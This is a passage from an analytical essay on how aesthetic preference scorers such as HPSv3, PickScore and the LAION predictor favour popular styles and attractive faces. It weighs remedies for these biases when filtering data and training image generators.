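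These shares limit what any model of average taste can achieve. Suppose a scorer knew the average rating of every picture exactly. If the ratings follow bell curves, the chance that one person's preference between two random pictures matches the scorer's is

*1/2 + arcsin(√(1 − personal share)) / π*

The average preference would correctly predict about 79 per cent of a person's choices between faces and 67 per cent between abstract artworks. That is better than chance, and the average is the best single guess if a developer knows nothing about the user. But it would be wrong about one choice in five for faces and one in three for abstract artworks.

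The remaining women had to guess what other people would like. Their average ratings correlated with those of the women who rated by their own taste at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for artworks. People seem to know the common standard for faces, but abstract art has much less of one. Other kinds of art may have more, since Schepman, Rodway and colleagues found in *Shared liking and association valence for representational art but not abstract art* that people's tastes agree more about art that shows recognisable things.

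Leder and colleagues' participants were all young women, and most were psychology students in Vienna. A more varied group would probably agree less, which would lower both percentages.

### What happens when the prompt asks for an unattractive picture?

*Position* argues that these preferences are errors, based on its test of unconventional looks. In the test, each scorer compared an ordinary picture with one made from a prompt that asked for flaws. The researchers worded the flaws using the written descriptions of bad pictures that VisionReward's developers had given their raters. They used descriptions for 12 dimensions, such as lighting, colour and detail, and made the pictures with ten generators.

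HPSv3 did worst on this test. For example, on a prompt for a noisy, low-quality image with poor lighting, it scored the picture with those traits 0.17 and the conventional picture 11.56.

PickScore chose the worse-fitting picture in 15 per cent of cases, as often as GPT-5 Chat, a general model that the researchers used to check their main judge. Some of PickScore's apparent errors may therefore come from pairs on which reasonable judges differ. This makes the test weak evidence against PickScore, though it is good evidence against HPSv3 and HPSv2.1.

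A defender of preference models could reply that the test measured the wrong thing, because the judge decided which picture fitted the prompt, whereas the models predict which picture people like. Under HPSv2's guidelines, a clear advantage in looks outweighs fit to the prompt, so HPSv2.1 may be predicting its raters' choices correctly when it scores the clean picture higher.

These preferences are a fair record of what the raters liked, but not of what the user wants. A contractor rating an ugly picture has no reason to want it, while the person whose prompt asked for it presumably does. PickScore was trained on the choices of people who wrote their own prompts, which may be why it did better. Its short training may also have left it closer to the original CLIP, which did better still.

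The conflict matters more once developers train generators with these scores. DanceFlux is a version of the open generator FLUX.1 Dev trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards. When *Position* gave it the rewritten prompts, about 64 per cent of its pictures showed the requested flaws no better than its pictures from the ordinary captions did.

The researchers also wrote 30 neutral prompts with a gap for an emotion and used BLIP to score how well each face showed the emotion requested. FLUX.1 Dev scored about the same for happy faces (0.50) and angry ones (0.51). DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces and only 0.27 for angry ones.

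Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore did less harm here too. It didn't significantly reduce how often the model followed the rewritten prompts (p = 0.57), although HPSv3 rated the images as more polished.

A generator can make polished pictures and still follow requests for flawed ones. For ordinary captions, pictures from Google's Nano Banana average 12.1 on HPSv3, close to FLUX.1 Dev's 12.2. When the prompts ask for flaws, Nano Banana's average falls to 2.7 and FLUX.1 Dev's only to 9.1, which suggests that Nano Banana follows those prompts more closely. This weakens the argument that a generator must ignore unusual requests to please most people.

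### Does a low score for a famous painting show an error?

*Position* also reports that HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while attractive AI-generated images typically score between 10 and 15. Many paintings from the art dataset LAPIS scored below zero.

But these scores are weaker evidence of error than the tests with rewritten prompts. *The Scream* is important in art history, but most people may not find it pleasant to look at, and they might choose a glossy landscape over it, as HPSv3's scores predict. The paintings and the AI-generated images also have different prompts, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

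LAPIS could provide a better test because it includes people's ratings of the paintings. If HPSv3 ranked the paintings roughly as those people did, its low scores for unusual works would be a fair record of taste. The low scores would be errors if people liked many of the paintings that scored below zero.

### Whose taste does the average represent?

Taylor and colleagues object more broadly that any attempt to express a picture's aesthetic quality as one number will be deeply flawed, because such judgements depend on personal taste and cultural values. A single scale turns the raters' taste into a standard for everyone, and the raters for the LAION predictor were mainly western photographers and AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues want developers to measure properties they can describe, such as photorealism, and to say which ones they have chosen to favour, rather than build a better universal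 scorer.

Averaging can also misrepresent the taste of the group that supplied the ratings, because it penalises pictures that divide people. The table gives a rough idea of how much, using Leder and colleagues' ratings from 1 to 7 and assuming they follow bell curves.

| | Faces | Abstract artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 2.97 | 3.18 |
| Share that a typical participant would place above 5 | 6.8% | 8.8% |
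| Share with an average rating above 5 | 3.1% | 0.4% |

A typical participant would give a rating above 5 to a slightly larger share of the artworks than of the faces. But a filter that kept only pictures with an average rating above 5 would keep about eight times as large a share of the faces as of the artworks, because people mostly love the same faces but different artworks. This may be one reason none of WikiArt's abstract paintings reaches 6 on the LAION predictor. It can't be the only reason, since their median score is also low.

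A defender of averages can point out that the photographs in the LAION predictor's training data had about 210 ratings each, so their scores don't reflect one person's whims. They can also argue that describing properties still requires a choice, because a developer who measures photorealism must decide how much of it to keep.

The best defence of favouring popular styles is that a generator has to draw something when the prompt is vague. If 60 per cent of users prefer one style and 40 per cent another, always drawing the first pleases 60 per cent of them. Drawing each style in proportion to its support pleases only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent.

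This answer is right for a single picture, but many generators offer several at once, and a set that includes both styles would give every user something they like. Consistent with this, people in an experiment described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology liked AI-generated images tailored to them more than untailored ones, and as much as real art.

The defence also depends on whose preferences a scorer averages. *Position* notes that 89 per cent of HPSv3's annotators were aged 18 to 40. They also had to reach 80 per cent agreement with professional artists to qualify, and the developers discarded pairs on which the annotators' choice was uncertain. A defender could argue that this makes HPSv3 a record of informed judgement, which may be an advantage, but it would then no longer be a record of what people in general like.

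Shared taste can also come from shared experience. Chamberlain describes an experiment in which adults and four-year-olds both paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. She also cites research on a theory that people like colours they associate with pleasant objects. The theory predicted preferences well in the United States, but not among the Himba people of Namibia. A scorer trained on one group's ratings may therefore record what that group is used to seeing.

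Generators could change what people are used to. *Position* calls this "reversed alignment", in which users adapt to the taste built into the model. If people come to like what they see often, polished AI images could make a scorer's preference for polish more accurate over time. *Position* doesn't measure this effect, so its size is unknown.

Taylor and colleagues' objection is strongest for art, where their audit found the clearest differences in score and people disagree most. It is weaker for faces, though personal taste matters considerably there too.

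### Applying a test to three cases

A scorer's preference for a subject or style is legitimate when the prompt leaves that choice open and the user shares the preference. It is an error when it contradicts the prompt, or when someone uses it as evidence that a picture is well made.

Researchers could apply this test by showing the prompt's writer two pictures and asking separately which fits the prompt better, which is better made and which the writer would rather keep. They would then compare the scorer's choice with each answer. Pick-a-Pic's users chose only which picture they would rather keep, and *Position*'s judge assessed only which fit the prompt better.

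When a developer filters training images with an aesthetic predictor, the developer's purpose determines whether favouring landscapes is an error, because the filter has no user and the predictor ignores captions. Schuhmann built the LAION predictor to find attractive images, and favouring landscapes is reasonable in a collection meant to please many people. It is an error if the developer wants to remove badly made pictures, because a mediocre landscape can pass while an excellent photograph of a spanner fails. This is the more serious concern, since developers often describe aesthetic filtering as removing low-quality images. It affects users who later ask the trained model for spanners, and they never see which images the filter discarded.

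The prompt "a photo of a face" doesn't specify attractiveness, and Mannering and colleagues found that people tend to rank attractive faces higher. An attractive face is therefore a defensible default for a single picture, though a user illustrating a health leaflet may want ordinary faces. The default also suits users only if they share the other preferences that come with it. When Mannering and colleagues trained a generator with PickScore, lighter skin also appeared, and someone who likes attractive faces hasn't asked for that.

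A preference for attractive people is an error on a leaderboard that is supposed to compare picture quality, because a generator could rise in the ranking by drawing prettier people. It is also an error when the prompt specifies an unattractive face and optimisation with HPSv2.1 produces an attractive one, even if many people would prefer it.

If the user asks for a photograph and the scorer ranks an anime drawing higher because of its style, that is an error, even if anime is popular. The experiments described so far don't measure how often this happens. Ban and colleagues observed photorealistic pictures for prompts that asked for cartoons, which is an error for the same reason.

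The drift towards anime that Liu and colleagues reported is harder to judge, because it occurred when the prompt didn't ask for photography. If a prompt names no style, someone making pictures for an anime forum might welcome anime, but someone illustrating a news article probably wouldn't.

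## What reduces these preferences, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce these preferences at every stage, from the questions they ask raters to the way they train a generator. The most clearly measured remedy is a correction that removes most of the link between attractiveness and score, but it works only for a trait that someone has identified and can measure. Most other remedies slow a preference down or replace it with one the developer has chosen.

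### Asking raters a different question

The easiest change is to ask raters about fidelity instead of taste, which weakened people's preference for attractive faces but didn't remove it. Mannering and colleagues suspect that ImageReward's low correlation with attractiveness also comes from the rest of its annotation procedure. Annotators write descriptions and give numerical quality ratings before they rank the images, which may direct their attention to quality and make them spend longer on each image.

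Mannering and colleagues also suggest collecting ratings on several dimensions, but they didn't test this. Their results for MPS suggest it may not be enough. MPS's annotators rated aesthetics, detail and match with the prompt separately, yet its score still had a correlation of 0.49 with edited attractiveness. The halo effect, people's tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities, may be one reason. A rater who likes a face may also rate the image higher for detail. Mannering and colleagues report a single MPS score for each image, so a score for detail alone might still be less correlated with attractiveness.

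A model trained on answers about fidelity no longer predicts which of two well-made pictures people would prefer. That is fine for a leaderboard of picture quality, but a drawback for a service that has to choose which picture to show.

### Filtering within each subject

A developer can keep the best-scoring images of each subject, as Ma and colleagues did when they gathered photographs for HPSv3, instead of applying one cutoff to the whole collection. In an invented example, a developer wants to keep 300 of 1,000 images, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5.

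| Subject | In the collection | Kept with one cutoff of 5.0 | Kept with the top 30% of each subject | Subject's own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 500 (50%) | 200 (67%) | 150 (50%) | 5.1 |
| Landscapes | 300 (30%) | 90 (30%) | 90 (30%) | 5.0 |
| Tools | 200 (20%) | 10 (3%) | 60 (20%) | 4.4 |

Separate cutoffs for each subject keep the original mix, but they replace 50 portraits scoring between 5.0 and 5.1 with 50 photographs of tools scoring between 4.4 and 5.0. The training set loses quality if the tool photographs are worse, but not if they score lower only because they show tools. A person could tell which is true by comparing the two sets of 50, but not from the scores alone.

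This method corrects only the differences between groups. If the scorer favours young faces, the top 30 per cent of portraits will still contain too many of them. Dividing portraits by age would fix that, but every division needs labels, and 20 subjects, 10 styles and 3 age groups already make 600 groups. The method also preserves faults in the original mix, such as the surplus of men and young adults in LAION-5B.

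For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues used clusters instead of labels. In a later stage of training, they grouped images with similar embeddings, grouped those clusters into larger ones, and sampled from them so that rare kinds of picture stayed in the data and common ones made up less of it. A vision-language model named the clusters and flagged doubtful ones, and people reviewed those before the team dropped any. The team also searched the captions for about 5 million concepts from Wikipedia, favoured images that mentioned rare ones, and checked that none had disappeared completely. The resulting mix is more even than the original, but Lee and colleagues don't measure how the procedure changed the generator's pictures.

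They also filtered for particular faults. When their generator kept drawing flat-colour backgrounds and borders, they looked for direct signs, such as a high share of pure white or black pixels. A filter like this can keep images with deliberate blur, which a general quality score might remove. They argue that even an undesirable image can be useful if its caption describes it accurately, because the generator learns which words go with the fault and can later be steered away from it.

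### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues left the scorers unchanged and adjusted their output:

*adjusted score = S + β₀·A + β₁*

*S* is the original score, *A* is the attractiveness of the face as estimated by a network, and β₀ and β₁ are two numbers fitted to minimise

*squared change in the scores + λ × I(A; adjusted score)*

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals, and the second penalises any remaining link with attractiveness. The number λ controls the balance between the two terms, and the researchers set it to eight times the variance of the scores. When attractive faces score higher, β₀ should be negative.

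Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the mutual information, so β₁ affects only the squared change. That change is smallest when β₁ is −β₀ times the average attractiveness, which leaves the average score unchanged.

The researchers made 10,000 images with each of five generators, fitted the two numbers on 1,000 of them and tested the result on the other 9,000. The table gives the correlation between attractiveness and score.

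| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 3.5, before | Stable Diffusion 3.5, after | All five generators, before | All five generators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.35 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.10 to 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| PickScore | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| MPS | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 to 0.31 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

The correction changes the scores very little. With score and attractiveness both in standard deviations, HPSv3's fall from 0.33 to 0.09 requires a β₀ of about −0.24. This lowers the score of a face one standard deviation more attractive than average by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the adjusted scores still correlate at 0.97 with the originals.

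The correction may remove some real quality. If a generator draws attractive faces more cleanly, subtracting points for attractiveness also subtracts points for clean drawing. The correction should also depend on the prompt. Mannering and colleagues want attractiveness to count only when the prompt asks for it, and their test prompts never did. With a prompt like "a beautiful woman", the same formula would penalise images for matching the prompt.

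The correction also wouldn't correct a leaderboard's rankings, because β₁ was fitted separately for each generator. Each generator's average score stays almost the same, so one that draws prettier faces keeps its lead. A leaderboard would need one pair of numbers for all the generators.

The largest limit is that this method needs a way to estimate *A*. Mannering and colleagues could train a network to estimate attractiveness because the photographs in CelebA-HQ came with labels for it. A developer could add terms for youth or anime in the same way, given a reliable classifier for each, but can't subtract a preference that nobody has noticed. If the adjusted score is used as a reward, the generator could also exploit the attractiveness network as well as the scorer, for example by drawing a face that people find attractive but the network scores low.

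### Limiting how far training goes

Developers can also keep the scorer as it is and penalise the generator for moving away from the original model. This penalty, whose strength is β, weakens a subject prior, but it weakens the reward for better drawing by the same factor. Mao and colleagues lost most of the gain in PickScore when they applied it. They describe the penalty as hard to set, since a large β holds back useful training and a small one doesn't prevent reward hacking.

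GRPO also clips its updates. For each denoising step, it divides the current generator's probability of taking that step by the previous version's probability, and calls the ratio *r*. Training then maximises the average of

*the smaller of r × advantage and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage*

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. If a picture has a positive advantage, raising *r* above 1 + ε earns nothing more. With ε = 0.1, one update has no reason to make a favoured step more than 10 per cent likelier. But the next update starts from the new version, and 20 such updates could multiply the probability by 1.1²⁰, or 6.7. Clipping slows the growth of a preference without setting a final limit on it.

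Training on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures can cause a different kind of drift. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the preferred picture's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the original model. Lee and colleagues found that their generator often did this by making both pictures less likely. In an invented example, the preferred picture's probability falls from 10 to 8 per cent and the rejected one's from 10 to 2 per cent. The ratio between them rises from 1 to 4, which improves the DPO objective, but the lost 10 percentage points go to pictures that nobody compared. In Krea 2 this drift eventually produced fine-grained visual artefacts, so the team added another term to the training objective to limit it.

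### Combining scorers

Averaging several scorers helps when their preferences differ. If one scorer adds 0.4 for vivid colours and another subtracts 0.4, the average is zero. But if both add 0.4 for an attractive face, the average is still 0.4.

*Follow-Your-Preference* tested a combination of nine scorers. It ranked the 16 candidate fillings for each masked picture with each scorer, averaged the ranks, and trained the inpainting model on the best and worst. GPT-4 then rated the results for aesthetic quality, structure and match with the prompt.

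| Training data chosen by | BrushNet on BrushBench | BrushNet on EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill on EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| All nine scorers | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The combination never beats the better of HPSv2 and PickScore here, but it always beats the worse one, so it is useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which scorer suits a generator. With more training data, GPT-4's ratings fell for the models trained on HPSv2's choices, while the combination gave the best results overall. But it requires nine scores for every candidate, or 144 for each masked picture.

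The same paper suggests that HPSv2 and many other scorers may share some biases, and the attractiveness results support this. PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS all gave higher scores to faces edited to look more attractive, so averaging their scores would keep the preference.

Adding a second reward that measures something else doesn't necessarily help. Hong and colleagues combined HPSv2 with an object detector, and the pictures remained oversaturated. The detector rewards the right objects but has no term for colour, so it didn't counteract HPSv2's preference for saturated images.

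They had more success with a reward aimed at a specific fault. Using about 200 labelled images, they refined a prompt for a vision-language model to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the model's estimated probability that the picture contains none. This reward scored the cleaner picture higher in 80 per cent of their test pairs, compared with 53 per cent for HPSv2. When they trained Janus-Pro-1B with this reward added to HPSv2, GPT-4o's rating for realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while its rating for aesthetic quality fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Both were still well above the untrained model's ratings. The drop in aesthetic quality may be a real loss, or GPT-4o may itself favour vivid pictures.

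Balancing several rewards is also difficult. Mao and colleagues trained a generator with both PickScore and a reward for legible text. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the original model's 21.70. They attribute this to the rewards' different sensitivities, which make it hard to choose how much weight to give each one.

Lee and colleagues used four rewards for Krea 2, covering aesthetics, prompt-following, legible text and structural faults such as extra fingers. For prompt-following, they divided each prompt into requirements that a model could check one by one. This should protect whatever the user specified, but the aesthetic reward can still influence details the prompt left open, such as the age of a person on a bench.

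A reward for variety affects the details a prompt leaves open. Krea 2 comes with a language model that expands short prompts. During training, this model tended to settle on one safe style, so the team rewarded it when the pictures made from one prompt had different embeddings. When the team gradually reduced this reward, the pictures quickly became less varied, so they kept it on throughout. Such a reward doesn't specify which differences matter, so a group of pictures could vary in background and lighting while all showing a young woman.

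### Learning the reward from reference images

A generator can learn to exploit a fixed scorer's flaws over thousands of training steps, so Mao and colleagues kept updating the scorer. They collected reference images that they considered good and compared the average reward for these with the average for the generator's pictures. Whenever the generator's pictures scored higher, they took it as a sign of reward hacking and retrained part of PickScore to score the references above them.

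The resulting generator reached 22.78 on the original PickScore, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary training. Expert evaluators preferred its image quality to that of the ordinarily trained generator 70 per cent of the time. But Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training with PickScore still tended to reduce quality compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3.

They then replaced PickScore with DINO, a vision network trained without any preference data. They trained a small classifier on top of it to tell reference images from generated ones, and rewarded the generator for images that the classifier labelled as reference images. Evaluators preferred this generator to Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics 72.4 per cent of the time.

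This removes PickScore's preferences, but the reference images introduce others. Mao and colleagues made theirs with Qwen-Image, so they were training their generator to resemble another one. The choice of references strongly affected the result. Stable Diffusion 3 moved towards anime when the references were anime images, and towards science fiction when they were science-fiction images. In a separate test, 200 references worked about as well as 1,000. A developer who chose a few hundred references carelessly could accidentally give the generator a new bias towards a particular style.

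### Comparing two wordings of the prompt

SRPO, a training method from 2025, scores each image against a positive and a negative prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a face" and "an oversaturated photo of a face", and uses the difference between the two scores as the reward.

PickScore's formula, *T · t(p) · f(x)*, shows why this could reduce a subject prior. The difference between the two scores is

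*T · (t(p₁) − t(p₂)) · f(x)*

The part of the text embedding that all prompts share cancels out, which removes any fixed bonus that PickScore gives to young faces or bright colours regardless of the prompt. The cancellation may be only partial for scorers with other formulas, such as HPSv3.

The fixed part may also contain useful knowledge, such as a general penalty for malformed hands, and that cancels too. The remaining difference depends on the chosen words. If "realistic" tends to accompany pictures of men in the scorer's training data, it could favour men. Mao and colleagues describe SRPO's benefit as efficiency, so it remains unclear how much SRPO changes the subjects that a generator draws.

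### Choosing a taste on purpose

Krea had criticised the LAION predictor's biases, and it went further by arguing that a generator tuned to "global" user preference is suboptimal (quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, 2025). It trained FLUX.1 Krea towards a style of its own choosing instead.

Krea fine-tuned the generator on selected images, then trained it on the company's own preference data using TPO, a variant of preference optimisation. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, fewer than a million carefully chosen images worked better than larger sets of mixed quality. Public preference datasets tended to add symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's announcement, attributes this to a compromise between incompatible tastes.

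Whether a compromise is bad depends on how quickly people's liking falls as a picture gets further from their ideal. Suppose half of users like muted colours, at 3 on a scale of vividness, and half like strong ones, at 9. If a user's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from their ideal, a picture at 6 gives everyone a dissatisfaction of 9. A picture at 3 gives half the users 0 and the other half 36, an average of 18, so the compromise is better. But if people like only pictures within 2 points of their ideal, a picture at 6 pleases nobody and a picture at 3 pleases half. Krea's argument holds only if tastes are closer to this second case.

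Black Forest Labs, Krea's partner, says that FLUX.1 Krea beat earlier open generators in human preference tests and matched Black Forest Labs' own closed model, FLUX1.1 [pro]. If so, a narrower style did little to reduce general popularity, but the company making this claim is promoting the product. Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service.

Krea (2026) announced Krea 2 on 12 May as its first generator built from scratch, and aimed it at a wide range of styles instead of one polished default. The system still reflects the company's taste in several ways. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on a small, hand-picked set of attractive images, saying they wanted to bias it towards such images. People at the company supplied all the human preference labels, and the team trained the aesthetic reward on preference data from the same stage. The prompt expander's training data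 also contained extra artistic images and a slight bias towards photography, although the team says it didn't want to impose a house style.

Users can avoid some of these preferences with Krea 2 Raw, a version that Krea published without preference training, alongside the faster Krea 2 Turbo. The recommended settings for Raw are 52 denoising steps with guidance, which runs the network twice per step, compared with 8 steps without guidance for Turbo. A picture from Raw therefore takes about 13 times as many runs of the network as one from Turbo. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* describes a larger version with "softer post-training" and says it is strongest on photorealism, expressive styles and raw looks such as grain and motion blur.

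Krea 2 also lets users supply pictures as examples of the style they want and set how strongly each one applies. Users can then choose the style themselves, but during development, subjects from the example pictures often appeared in the results too. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating style from content, and they trained a separate module to reduce it.

A personalised reward would go further and learn each user's taste. It could add a term for the user to the shared score:

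*score for a user = shared score + personal adjustment*

Personalisation could help most where people disagree most. Based on figures from Leder and colleagues, even a perfect model of average taste would wrongly predict about a third of a person's choices between abstract artworks. But the researchers needed two sessions of 200 ratings from each participant to separate lasting taste from chance, and few users of an image generator would provide that many. Weights & Biases lists personalisation among Krea's long-term aims.

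A personalised reward would also learn the user's own preferences for particular subjects. Someone who usually picks young, attractive faces would get more of them, even in pictures where ordinary faces would work better.
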